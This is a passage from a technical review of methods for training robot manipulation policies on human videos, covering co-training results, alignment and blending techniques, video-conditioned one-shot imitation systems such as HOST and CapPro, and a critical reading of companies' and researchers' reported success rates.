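The egg-task results suggest that varied robot training made the network better at learning from human videos, rather than simply better at everything. The robot's score kept climbing as the earlier training became more varied, but only when human videos were included. Without them it levelled off, because the added robot recordings still didn't include sorting.

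Kareer and colleagues think this happens because the network learns to represent the two bodies in a common way. To check, they gave each trained model human and robot observations, averaged 200 of its output vectors for each observation, and plotted the averages with t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other on a flat map. For the model without robot training, the human and robot points formed separate clouds. The clouds overlapped more as the earlier training became more varied.

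This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the overlap caused the improvement. Maps made with t-SNE can distort distances, and overlap and performance both rose with the variety of training. Kareer and colleagues mention earlier, smaller studies in which co-training helped although the representations stayed separate, so overlap may not be necessary. A stronger test would increase the overlap while keeping the earlier training fixed.

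They also compared human videos with a similar amount of data from the target robot. For the eggs and the dresser, the videos were nearly as good. For clearing a table, they report 65% with robot data and 25% with human data, which is hard to reconcile with the 63% they report for human videos elsewhere in the paper. On that task they also tried 400 demonstrations from a different robot arm. Like the human videos, these improved on the baseline but were less effective than data from the target robot, which fits the idea that a person can be treated as another robot body.

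### Matching and blending movements

Most laboratories don't have Physical Intelligence's collection of robot recordings. In *ImMimic*, Liu, Shin and colleagues used 100 human videos and five robot demonstrations per task. They paired similar moments from the human and robot data and trained the network on blends of each pair to help it connect the two.

They first retarget the human hand to the robot with the AnyTeleop objective. Pairing the moments takes more than lining up frame numbers, because a person moved a cube in 2.7 seconds on average, while steering a robot gripper through the same task took 8.3. ImMimic uses dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence to fit another. Let $d_{i,j}$ be the difference between human frame $i$ and robot frame $j$. The cost of the best match up to that pair is

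$$C_{i,j} = d_{i,j} + \min\left(C_{i,j-1},\ C_{i-1,j},\ C_{i-1,j-1}\right)$$

Each step of the match moves forward in both recordings or in only one, and never backwards in either. Once the match has paired the hand's release of the cube with the gripper's release, it can't pair a later human frame with the gripper's approach. One version of ImMimic measures $d$ from the positions, orientations and finger poses, and another from image features.

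The training examples are then weighted averages of each pair:

$$z^{\text{mix}} = \alpha z^{h} + (1-\alpha) z^{r}, \qquad a^{\text{mix}} = \alpha a^{h} + (1-\alpha) a^{r}$$

Here $z$ is the policy's input converted into numerical features, $a$ is the sequence of actions, and $h$ and $r$ stand for human and robot. If the human's next position is 40 cm along the table and the robot's is 44 cm, an $\alpha$ of 0.75 gives 41 cm and an $\alpha$ of 0.25 gives 43 cm. Liu and colleagues lower $\alpha$ during training, so the human examples gradually become more robot-like. The original robot demonstrations make up the other half of each training batch.

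They tested four robot bodies, or more exactly four end effectors on the same Franka arm. The tasks were picking up and placing a cube, pushing a cube, striking a target with a hammer, and flipping a bagel with a spatula. Adding up ten attempts at each task gives these totals:

| End effector | Robot data only | Plain co-training | ImMimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotiq gripper | 12/40 | 16/40 | 29/40 |
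| Fin Ray gripper | 31/40 | 32/40 | 35/40 |
| Allegro hand (four fingers) | 10/40 | 20/40 | 24/40 |
| Ability hand (five fingers) | 24/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 |

Results depend heavily on how the human and robot data are paired for blending. On two tasks with two of the end effectors, policies trained on pairs matched by movement succeeded in all 40 attempts, and those trained on pairs matched by image features succeeded in 31. Plain co-training succeeded in 29, but that total includes a test that Liu and colleagues score as 8 out of 10 here and 6 out of 10 in their main comparison. Averaging two unrelated movements usually produces a bad movement, and blending randomly chosen pairs led to 22 successes, slightly fewer than the 24 from training on robot data alone.

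After matching, the movements of both robotic hands were further from the human demonstrations than those of the two grippers, even though the hands look more human. This was partly because of how the hands attach to the arm. Liu and colleagues conclude that human videos help more when this distance is small, but their totals don't clearly show that. The Fin Ray gripper had the smallest distance and the smallest gain over robot data alone, although it also had the least room to improve.

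Some failures came mostly from the design of the robot hand, which more video won't fix. The Ability hand never succeeded with the hammer, because its short thumb led to a crooked grasp. Even with a person controlling them, the Ability hand succeeded in only 22% of attempts and the Allegro hand in only 4%.

### Keeping out movements the robot can't perform

Blending reduces the difference between human and robot movements, but it still assumes that both follow versions of the same strategy. A person may pick up a plate by sliding their fingers underneath, while a gripper does better by pushing it. To measure how common such mismatches were, Pace and colleagues replayed human demonstrations on a robot arm through inverse kinematics, and about half failed.

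The method builds on diffusion policies, which produce actions by starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps. Training adds noise to a demonstrated action sequence at one of many levels $k$, and the network learns to remove it. At high noise levels, only the broad shape of the movement remains.

Adding noise to the recorded positions can hide the differences between human and robot movement while preserving the information about the task. Suppose people's hands pass the usual grasping point 2 cm lower than the robot's gripper does. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, an observer can tell from a single noisy position whether it came from a person or the robot with 84% accuracy. With 10 cm of noise, the accuracy drops to 54%, barely better than chance. But if two possible target objects are 30 cm apart, an observer can still identify the target with 93% accuracy at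 that noise level.

X-Diffusion trains a classifier $c$ to estimate the probability that a noisy action sequence $A^k$ came from the robot, given the current state $s$. The classifier sees human and robot examples equally often, so it can't do well by always guessing "human". For each human action sequence, the software finds the lowest noise level at which the classifier leans towards the robot:

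$$k^\star(A) = \min\{k : c(k, A^k, s) \ge 0.5\}$$

The policy then trains on robot actions at every noise level and on each human action only from $k^\star$ upwards:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[\ell(A,k)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{D_H}\left[\mathbf{1}\{k \ge k^\star(A)\}\ \ell(A,k)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. When a person grasps a pan from above, as the gripper would, $k^\star$ is low and the policy learns fine detail from the demonstration. If the person grasps it from the side, $k^\star$ is high and the policy learns little more than "go to the pan, then to the plate".

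Pace and colleagues tested five tasks with ten attempts each, using five robot demonstrations and 100 human ones per task. X-Diffusion did best on all five, and they report an average improvement in success of 16%. If that means percentage points, it is eight more successes in 50 attempts.

X-Diffusion compares the same network trained on all the human data, on a hand-filtered set of demonstrations that had worked when replayed on the robot, and on the data its own method selects. Removing the failed demonstrations helped, which supports the claim that naive mixing teaches the wrong movements. In the pan task and a plate-pushing task, for example, policies from earlier co-training methods attempted side grasps that the arm couldn't make. One of those methods, a co-trained version of Point Policy, sometimes did worse than training on five robot demonstrations alone. X-Diffusion also beat the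 hand-filtered set on every task, so even the demonstrations that failed on the robot contained something useful.

However, the classifier learns whether an action resembles the robot demonstrations, not whether the robot could perform it. With only five demonstrations, it may classify a feasible reach towards an unfamiliar part of the table as human. X-Diffusion would then use that reach only for coarse guidance and lose some good data, though this is a safer mistake than copying an impossible grasp.

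Physical Intelligence, by contrast, found that mixing works without special treatment. Robot pretraining probably explains much of the difference. X-Diffusion's policies learned what an arm can do from five robot demonstrations, while π0.5 learned it from a huge collection. With little or no robot pretraining, Physical Intelligence's policies didn't benefit from human video either.

### Unfamiliar scenes and familiar ones

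Even with a well-trained starting model, human video can have a cost. Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, tested π0.5 on a robot with two arms. Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026), in *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, trained one policy on five hours of robot recordings and another on the same recordings plus five hours of human video. These are the rates of overall task success:

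| Task | Scenes | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object into container | Unfamiliar | 20% | 40% |
| Cup onto saucer | Unfamiliar | 30% | 45% |
| Object into container | Familiar | 70% | 60% |
| Cup onto saucer | Familiar | 65% | 55% |

The human videos showed more varied objects and layouts, which probably helped the policy recognise the task in unfamiliar scenes. Doriwala and colleagues suggest that this variety also made the policy slightly less precise in familiar scenes. They emphasise that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar scenes shrank, from 50 points to 20 for the container and from 35 to 10 for the cup. But 10 points of each reduction came from doing worse in familiar scenes, so the gains of 20 and 15 points in unfamiliar scenes are a fairer measure of the improvement.

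They call the results conclusive, which seems too strong. They don't give the number of attempts, but the percentages would fit 20 per condition, which would make the familiar-scene losses two attempts each. They planned three tasks and report two. The co-trained policy also had twice as many hours of data. Without a third policy trained on ten hours of robot recordings, we can't tell whether the five hours of human video helped more than five extra hours of robot data would have.

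In the training data for the cup task, one arm passed the cup to the other, which placed it on the saucer, but the written instruction was only "place cup on saucer". The policy sometimes skipped the handover, or gave up on it and placed the cup with the first arm. In those cases it reproduced the outcome but not the whole motion. Doriwala and colleagues didn't count this as a failure, since the instruction didn't mention a handover, but it would be one if the robot were meant to copy the handover too.

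The benefit in new surroundings also appears in tasks that involve walking. *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents EgoHumanoid, which combines 100 robot episodes per task with 300 human ones for a humanoid 1.3 metres tall. The method shifts the human images to the robot's lower viewpoint and converts the person's walking into simple commands such as "forward" or "turn left". In scenes that only the human data covered, training on both kinds of data gave an average score of 82%, compared with 31% for robot data alone. In the laboratory the scores were 78% and 59%, so here adding human data didn't reduce performance in familiar surroundings.

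A policy trained only on the human episodes completed the first walking stage of all four tasks every time, but it was much worse at precise grasping. In the task of picking up a toy and putting it in a cart, it completed the grasping stage in 5% of attempts, compared with 15% for a policy trained only on robot data and 60% for one trained on both.

### How much robot data human video can replace

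Several companies expect human video to do much more than improve performance in new scenes. Skild AI argues in *Learning by watching human videos* (2026) that teleoperating robots can never produce enough varied data, and claims that its model learns new skills from video plus less than an hour of robot data. It gives no measured results.

DYNA-2 is a world-action model, which predicts future video frames and actions together. In a press release, Dyna Robotics (2026) says it pretrained the model on more than a million hours of egocentric human video and no robot data. The company reports that performance rose smoothly with every added hour, and that more pretraining alone raised success on precise manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%. The release doesn't name the tasks or give the number of trials. The release also compares DYNA-2 with the company's previous model, but on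 matched datasets, so the comparison tests the model's design more than the value of human video.

Both companies still use robot data to adapt the model to a task, up to an hour at Skild AI and a few hours at Dyna Robotics. They claim that human video can replace most of the rest. Physical Intelligence's egg and dresser results support this claim for adding a new task to a robot that is already well trained, because human video did nearly as well on those tasks as recordings from the target robot. HumanEgo and Phantom learned single tasks without robot demonstrations, though from videos that people had filmed for the purpose.

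For pretraining, Physical Intelligence's results are evidence against using human video alone, since human video became useful only after varied robot training. But they don't refute Dyna Robotics' claim, because Kareer and colleagues used 14 hours of human video for their four main tasks, and a million hours might teach a network things that 14 can't. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) offers some independent evidence that scale matters. Its researchers trained a VLA on over 20,000 hours of egocentric video and concluded that transfer to dexterous robots depends fundamentally on the amount of data. According to Doriwala and colleagues, however, the human pretraining worked best when followed by a smaller stage of training on matched human and robot data. The published evidence therefore favours using a lot of human video with some robot data, and the case for pretraining without robots rests mainly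 on Dyna Robotics' own claims.

### Brooks's objection about touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, thinks more video won't solve the problem. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, criticises the humanoid companies Figure and Tesla for training robots on the motions of human hands without data on force or touch. According to OODA Loop's *Famed roboticist says humanoid robot bubble is doomed to burst*, one of his reasons is that a human hand has about 17,000 specialised touch receptors, which no robot comes close to matching.

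Brooks also disputes the analogy with speech recognition and language models, where training on huge datasets worked well. He points out that engineers process sound before speech systems learn from it, using techniques from telephony, which had already established what a listener needs to hear. The technology site Notebookcheck quotes him as saying that grasping has no data with that kind of structure. Brooks has a commercial interest too, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

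Even Skild AI lists forces and touch among the things that videos don't show. The disagreement is over how much dexterity a robot can learn without them. Physical Intelligence's error counts partly support Brooks, because human video mostly reduced reasoning errors and left dexterity errors about as common as before on two of the four tasks. EgoHumanoid's trouble with grasping also fits his claim. But the egg task is evidence against a sweeping version of it, since dexterity errors fell from 43% to 15% after the robot learned from people handling something fragile.

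Brooks's objection also applies to most robot data. He notes that people who teleoperate robots get very little feedback about force or touch, so replacing human video with more teleoperation wouldn't resolve it.

Dyna Robotics says that with 13 minutes of data, DYNA-2 controlled a pair of five-fingered hands that twisted open a bottle cap. This would count against him more directly, but the release doesn't give a success rate or say whether the hands could open a tighter cap. To measure what touch adds, researchers could train two otherwise identical policies on the same videos, give one of them touch sensors, and compare them on caps of varying tightness. None of the co-training studies made such a comparison.

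## Giving the robot a human video at run time

A co-trained policy needs retraining for every new task. The alternative is to train the policy once with the video as an input, as in $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, V)$, and then give it a new clip for each task.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, distinguish fine-tuning from in-context learning by where the robot stores the task information. Fine-tuning puts it in the network's weights, while in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and supplies the information when the robot acts. Their example is a packing robot that can already grasp every part but needs a demonstration to learn the packing order. Better vision wouldn't help, because the parts on the table look the same whatever the right order is.

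A policy has to learn how to use a video, and for that it needs examples of videos together with the robot behaviour they call for. The basic training objective is

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(V,\,\tau)} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, V)$$

where $\tau$ is a robot recording of the task that the person does in $V$. The two don't have to match moment by moment, but the set of pairs has to be varied. If the robot sweeps in every training scene that contains a brush, the network can predict the right action from the scene and has no reason to use $V$. It needs similar scenes in which different videos call for different actions, and enough tasks that it can't simply memorise them. Such data is hard to get. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *HOST* that human videos and robot recordings are each abundant, while pairs showing the same behaviour are rare.

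### One gradient step per video

Yu, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *One-Shot Imitation from Observing Humans via Domain-Adaptive Meta-Learning*, treated the new video as a tiny training set. Their method adapts the policy with one step of gradient descent:

$$\phi = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\psi(\theta, \mathbf{d}^h)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights before the step, $\mathbf{d}^h$ is the human video, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\phi$ is the weights the robot then uses. An ordinary imitation loss would compare the policy's actions with the demonstrator's, but the video contains no actions, so the loss $\mathcal{L}_\psi$ is a small neural network with its own weights, $\psi$. It takes the policy's internal features for the video frames as input and outputs a single number.

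The loss network learns from other tasks, for which the researchers had both human videos and robot demonstrations. The software adapts the policy to a human video, then checks how well the adapted policy reproduces a robot demonstration $\mathbf{d}^r$ of the same task:

$$\min_{\theta,\psi} \sum_{\mathcal{T}} \sum_{\mathbf{d}^h} \sum_{\mathbf{d}^r} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}\left(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\psi(\theta, \mathbf{d}^h),\ \mathbf{d}^r\right)$$

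The sums run over the training tasks $\mathcal{T}$ and their demonstrations. The outer loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$ is low when the adapted policy assigns high probability to the recorded robot actions. Only this loss uses robot actions, so the policy can adapt to a new task from a human video alone.

A toy example shows how a loss without actions can produce the right action. Suppose the whole policy is one number $\theta$, where $+1$ means reaching for the left bowl and $-1$ for the right. Let $m$ be $+1$ if the person in the video uses the left bowl and $-1$ if she uses the right, and let the learned loss be $-\psi m \theta$. Its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $-\psi m$, so starting from $\theta = 0$ with $\alpha = 0.1$, the update gives $\phi = 0.1\,\psi m$. The robot demonstrations are fitted best by $\phi = m$, so training arrives at $\psi = 10$, and the updated policy then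 reaches for whichever bowl the person used. If every training video had used the left bowl, $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$ would have fitted equally well, and the robot would have reached left whatever the video showed.

Yu and colleagues tested a PR2 robot arm with new objects and a new demonstrator. The robot had to place an object in the correct one of three containers, push the correct one of two objects, or pick up an object and put it in the correct container. They had collected 1,293 robot demonstrations for placing, 640 for pushing and 1,008 for picking and placing, and as many human demonstrations.

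| Method | Placing | Pushing | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last frame of the video as an extra input | 36.1% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Whole video as input to a recurrent network | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5.6% |
| Gradient step, loss computed frame by frame | 76.7% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Gradient step, loss computed across frames | 93.8% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

On the placing task, the two methods without a gradient step did about as well as guessing, since a random choice among three containers would succeed a third of the time. The loss also had to combine information from several frames, because a single frame often doesn't show which object the person is about to push.

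In another pushing test, a phone filmed the demonstrator in a different room and from a different angle. The robot succeeded in 81.8% of trials when the training videos had included the demonstrator's background, and in 66.7% and 72.7% with two new backgrounds. It chose the wrong object once in 33 trials with the familiar background and four or five times with each new one. Clumsy pushes caused five or six failures in every condition, so the lower success rates with new backgrounds came mostly from misidentifying the object.

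Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show a robot learning an entirely new motion from one video. The robot had practised placing and pushing many times, and the video only showed it which object to use.

### From one vector to the whole video

BC-Z (2021) dropped the gradient step. One network compresses the video into a task vector $z = q(V)$, and the policy $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, z)$ takes that vector as an input. The vector scales and shifts the features inside the policy's image network, so the same picture can lead to different actions. BC-Z trained on about a hundred tasks. An extra training term pulled each video's vector towards one computed from the task's written description, so the vector for a video of someone wiping a table ends up near the vector for "wipe the table".

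Training $z$ to resemble the description helps the network discard the person's sleeve and the colour of the wall. The network may also discard details the description omits, such as the path of the rope in a cleat hitch, because this training does less to preserve them. The network computes $z$ before the robot moves, so $z$ has to contain every detail the robot will need later.

Vid2Robot (2024) keeps more of the video available while the robot acts. As Chen, Wang and colleagues describe it, one network converts the video into a set of tokens, and the policy uses them through cross-attention. In its standard form, cross-attention computes

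$$c_t = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

The query $q_t$ is computed from the robot's current observation. Each video token $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, both vectors of length $d$. Tokens whose keys match the query get large weights. When the gripper is next to the brush, most of the weight can go to the moment when the person grasps it. A few seconds later, most of the weight can go to the sweeping.

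Vid2Robot also trains with temporal cycle consistency. For a frame in one video, it finds the most similar frame in a second video of the same task, then finds the frame in the first video most similar to that one. If this isn't the original frame, the loss penalizes the network. The network learns to give similar features to frames from the same stage of a task, provided that each stage in one video has exactly one counterpart in the other.

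### Skill codes shared by both bodies

XSkill (2023) and UniSkill (2025) try to avoid needing human-robot pairs by learning codes for short pieces of behaviour from unpaired videos. XSkill cuts human and robot videos into brief clips and assigns each clip to one of a limited number of learned prototypes. Training forces the human clips to spread roughly evenly over all the prototypes, and does the same with the robot clips, so the network can't use half the prototypes for hands and half for grippers. Ideally, a clip of a person opening a drawer gets the same code as a clip of a robot opening one.

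At run time, XSkill turns the human video into a sequence of codes. Another network uses the robot's current state to select the code that applies, and a policy trained on robot recordings carries it out. Spreading clips evenly across prototypes works best when people and robots perform a similar mix of actions. If the human videos contain a lot of stirring and the robot recordings contain none, the stirring clips have to share prototypes with something else the robot does.

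UniSkill has no fixed set of prototypes. It learns a code for the change between two frames:

$$z_t = E(I_t, I_{t+k}), \qquad \hat{I}_{t+k} = F(I_t, z_t)$$

The encoder $E$ takes a frame and another from a moment later and produces a code. The predictor $F$ has to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and the code. Because the earlier frame already shows the body and the room, the code only has to describe what changed. A hand reaching for a drawer handle and a gripper reaching for it can then get similar codes, though the objective doesn't guarantee this. Camera shake also changes the picture, so some of the code may describe the shake.

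A human video can only select or combine what the robot's policy can already do. Both systems still learn their actions from robot recordings.

### When the person uses both hands at once

Even good codes don't solve mismatched execution, in which the person and the robot follow different procedures. Suppose a woman lays a table by putting down a cup and a fork at the same time, one with each hand. A one-armed robot has to place them one at a time. After it places the cup, its table has a cup and no fork, a situation that never occurs in the video.

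Cycle consistency fails here because a frame showing both hands at work corresponds to two moments in the robot recording, and the method allows only one match. Dynamic time warping, which ImMimic used to pair movements of different speeds, also fails. Once it has matched the whole human clip to the robot placing the cup, it can't return to the beginning of the clip to match the robot placing the fork.

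*One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution* (2024) introduces RHyME, which compares whole sequences using optimal transport. In its standard form, for $n$ human frames and $m$ robot frames,

$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, c_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the difference between the features of human frame $i$ and robot frame $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the share of the match assigned to that pair. Unlike the other two methods, this one can divide a frame. With two human frames that each show both hands, and four robot frames, two for the cup and two for the fork, each human frame has a weight of ½ and each robot frame ¼. Each human frame can give ¼ to a cup frame and ¼ to a fork frame, and every robot frame then has a match. The total cost is low if the features of the two-handed frames are reasonably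 close to those of both robot actions.

RHyME uses this cost to create the missing human-robot pairs. For each part of a long robot recording, it finds the short human clip with the lowest cost, then joins these clips into an artificial human video. The policy trains on the robot recording with that video as its prompt. A clip of a person using both hands can therefore be matched to two successive robot actions.

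Basic optimal transport ignores the order of frames, so a clip of someone opening a jar might match a clip of someone closing one. Features that represent movement as well as single images would make this mistake less likely.

On real kitchen tasks, RHyME consistently outperformed XSkill, whether or not the human videos used as prompts had appeared in training. In another experiment, fine-tuning the image network on short clips of the robot and demonstrator doing the same task improved both systems. RHyME without this fine-tuning still did significantly better than XSkill with it, so its advantage came mainly from how it matches sequences. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Teaches Robots Tasks from a Single How-To Video*, RHyME needed 30 minutes of robot data and achieved over 50% higher task success than earlier approaches. If that is a relative gain, it could mean an increase from 20%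 to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

### How HOST ties predictions to the video

HOST, released in July 2026 by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology, the company X Square Robot and Tsinghua University, changes what the policy predicts. Earlier policies learned to predict the robot's movement over a fixed period. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the video a passive background input, because the person and the robot work at different speeds, so the next second of robot movement doesn't correspond to any particular part of the video.

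The method first puts the person and the robot on a shared scale of task progress. An alignment network converts each frame into 128 numbers, and a version of dynamic time warping pairs human and robot frames in order. The network trains on pairs of recordings of the same task, using cycle consistency and the total mismatch between paired frames, so nobody has to label any frames. At events that people had marked for checking, the matched positions were off by an average of 0.006 of the task, compared with 0.079 when frames were matched by the fraction of time elapsed. For a 30-second task, these errors are about 0.2 and 2.4 seconds.

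The alignment gives two lookup functions. For robot frame $t$, $\text{vid}(t)$ is the video frame at the same stage of the task, and for video frame $k$, $\text{rob}(k)$ is the corresponding robot frame. The policy has to predict what the robot sees and does at

$$t_i = \text{rob}(\text{vid}(t) + i), \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, 31$$

Suppose the robot takes three times as long as the person, so that robot frame 90 matches video frame 30. The next 32 frames of video run from frame 30 to frame 61, so the target runs from robot frame 90 to robot frame 183. A fixed stretch of 32 robot frames would have ended at frame 121 whatever the person did. If another video shows someone doing the same thing at half the speed, 32 frames from the same point in the task cover half as much of it, and the target ends around robot frame 137. The correct target for the same robot image now depends on the video, so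 training pushes the network to use the video.

At run time HOST no longer needs the alignment network. A single model, built on a video generator, produces three outputs in order. It estimates how far the robot has progressed within a window of 192 video frames, predicts four future views from the robot's own cameras, and then derives 32 actions from those predicted views. The model therefore converts the human demonstration into robot images before it chooses any movement. The robot carries out all 32 actions, and the software centres the window on the new position:

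$$\hat{q}_t = w_t + \lfloor \hat{p}_t L \rfloor, \qquad w_{t+1} = \hat{q}_t - \lfloor L/2 \rfloor$$

Here $w_t$ is the first frame of the window, $L$ is its length, $\hat{p}_t$ is the estimated progress within it, and $\hat{q}_t$ is the corresponding frame of the video. If the window starts at frame 100 and the progress estimate is 0.75, this puts the robot at frame 244, and the next window starts at frame 148. The start can never move backwards, so if someone undoes a step whose part of the video has already left the window, the robot probably can't return to it.

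Chen, Wang and colleagues tested both parts of the design on the same set of new tasks. They varied how HOST uses the video (the table's first four rows), and they removed stages from the model's sequence of predictions while keeping the tied targets (the last three rows).

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Whole video as input | 21% |
| Window of video chosen by elapsed time | 29% |
| Window chosen by task progress | 45% |
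| Targets also tied to the video (complete HOST) | 62% |
| Actions predicted directly from the video | 34% |
| Progress estimated first | 43% |
| Future views predicted alongside the actions | 55% |

Predicting future views added 12 points even when the actions didn't depend on them, and deriving the actions from those views added another 7. This partly agrees with a finding that Chen, Wang and colleagues cite from Fast-WAM, another world-action model, where most of the benefit came from learning to predict video rather than from generating it at run time.

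### How well HOST learns new tasks

HOST reduces the need for human-robot pairs by training first on pairs of robot trajectories. In each pair, one trajectory supplies the video and another of the same task supplies the correct actions. Any large robot dataset with repeated tasks can provide such pairs; the one used for HOST has 193,462 trajectories covering 229 tasks. The second stage uses 5,847 human videos, each paired with robot trajectories of the same task. A version trained only on the human-robot pairs performed poorly, and success rose steadily with more first-stage data. The network apparently learns to follow a demonstration from the robot pairs, then learns from the human videos to do the same when the demonstration shows human hands.

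The test robot had two arms with two-finger grippers. Chen, Wang and colleagues chose 50 new tasks that required skills absent from the training data, recorded one human video for each, and ran 20 trials per task. They report that HOST acquired a workable skill on all 50. The 62% average covers only the subset of these tasks on which they also tested other methods, and they state no average for the full set.

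| Method | Input for each new task | Average success on the subset |
|---|---|---|
| HOST | One human video | 62% |
| Best competing one-video method | One human video | about 19% |
| Best language-conditioned policy | Written instruction | about 17% |
| Wall-OSS, fine-tuned | 50 robot demonstrations | 56% |

The competing one-video methods were Vid2Robot and AWDA, an earlier method that predicts waypoints. Vid2Robot's code isn't public, so the researchers reimplemented it. They also built each method's way of using the video into HOST's network. This gives a cleaner comparison of the mechanisms but doesn't measure how well the original Vid2Robot would have performed.

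Wall-OSS is a VLA, so its score shows how HOST compares with the usual way of teaching a robot a task. The 6-point difference is small. At 20 trials per task, it would take about 27 tasks for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors. The fine-tuned policies' scores were also still rising as demonstrations were added. The results support the claim that one video was about as good as 50 robot demonstrations for these tasks, but not that it was better.

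The saving in time is much larger. Recording 50 demonstrations and fine-tuning on them took 4.0 to 4.9 hours per task, while recording a video for HOST took an average of 29 seconds. The 29 seconds don't include the time the robot takes to perform the task or the original training, which used 64 processors for 600,000 steps.

Fine-tuning also damaged old skills. On seven tasks from the training set, the fine-tuned policies kept between 20% and 43% of their earlier performance, while HOST lost nothing because its weights don't change. This advantage may be smaller in practice, because the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, and a robot could recover its old skills by unloading them. But it would have to store a separate set for each task and know when to load it.

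HOST has a similar problem, since it stores one video per task. Each video is stored with the written instruction and a picture of the starting scene. When a task comes up again, HOST retrieves the most similar entry, or requires a new video if nothing is similar enough. Chen, Wang and colleagues warn that a large library may contain tasks too similar for this method to distinguish.

Success fell by 1 point under different lighting, 4 with unfamiliar objects, 6 in a different scene, and 9 when a person moved an object while the robot was working. The last result suggests that the robot can often resume the task at the right point after an interruption. All the tests used one type of robot.

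### Adding a video to an existing VLA

In *One-Shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to make the pretrained policy π0.5 accept a video. The obvious method, converting the video into tokens and putting them in front of the policy's usual input, reduced success on unseen tasks from 10.5% without a video to 6.9%, and on the training tasks from 64.4% to 43.5%.

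Their system, CapPro, selects the information first. It takes eight frames from the video, keeps 32 visual features from each, and marks how far through the video each frame is. Four tokens then combine these features with the robot's current view to represent the present phase of the task. During training, the model must also use the four tokens to generate a caption for that phase, such as "Move and rotate the fan". People wrote these captions for the training tasks, but the robot doesn't need them at run time.

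CapPro trained on 13 simulated tasks, each with 550 robot recordings and five real videos of a person. The test covered 26 unseen simulated tasks, with one human video and 200 attempts per task.

| Method | Small changes (6 tasks) | New objects or interactions (10) | Combined tasks (10) | All 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without video | 34.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Video tokens added directly | 25.2% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
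| Cross-attention in the style of Vid2Robot | 45.7% | 10.7% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| CapPro | 44.8% | 29.0% | 20.7% | 29.5% |

CapPro's advantage over the Vid2Robot-style policy appears only on the harder tasks, and it depends heavily on the captions. Using one caption for the whole task instead of one for each phase lowered success on unseen tasks from 29.5% to 12.7%, but raised it on training tasks from 68.9% to 76.5%. Testing only on training tasks would therefore have favored the version that was much worse at learning from a new video.

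In tests on a real robot, CapPro folded pants in 7 of 10 attempts and sorted workpieces into containers in 2 of 10. The policy without a video failed every attempt at both tasks. The training tasks included folding a short-sleeved garment, so the robot had some experience with cloth.

CapPro used 65 human videos in training, compared with HOST's 5,847. This fits Physical Intelligence's finding that human video becomes more useful once a policy has had varied robot training. The two success rates aren't comparable, though, because HOST was tested on different tasks and on a real robot.

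### One-shot claims from Generalist AI and Skild AI

Two robotics companies announced similar abilities in August 2026, but so far only their own tests support the claims. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. The model receives one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and its weights don't change. The company says it never trained the model to learn from examples and that the ability emerged from pretraining on large amounts of physical interaction data. If so, a policy might not need human-robot pairs to learn how to use a demonstration.

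But the 59% doesn't show that GEN-1.5 can learn from a human video, because the model's standard prompts contain sensor data and action trajectories, recorded by a person using a pair of handheld grippers or by the robot itself. These prompts supply the actions that a human video lacks, often from a gripper much like the robot's. Generalist AI says the robot can also copy a person's bare hands "in some cases", but gives no success rate.

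Skild AI trained its model S1 specifically to follow a human video given at run time. In the pretraining data, only a demonstration specifies the task, and the demonstration may come from a different scene, viewpoint or body. The company claims that S1 can follow one video through unfamiliar tasks lasting up to ten minutes. Mossalgue reports in *Skild's S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video* that S1 scored 66% with a video and 9% with a written instruction. The score averages progress over the steps of a task and includes attempts in which a person helped the robot recover, so it doesn't show how often the robot finished a whole task by itself. Skild AI estimates that additional training would need about 380 robot demonstrations to match the score from a single video. Additional training with 2,000 demonstrations reached 86%.

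## Policies that ignore the video and policies that copy it too closely

A policy that receives a human video can learn to ignore it if the scene already reveals the task. If the task in every training scene with bread and a basket is to put the bread in the basket, the policy can identify the task from the first camera image. This is a task-identity shortcut, in which the network only has to recognise which task it is.

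Information theory limits how much the video can help during training. If the loss is based on log probabilities, the largest possible improvement from using the video $V$ is

$$I(a; V \mid o) = H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid o, V)$$

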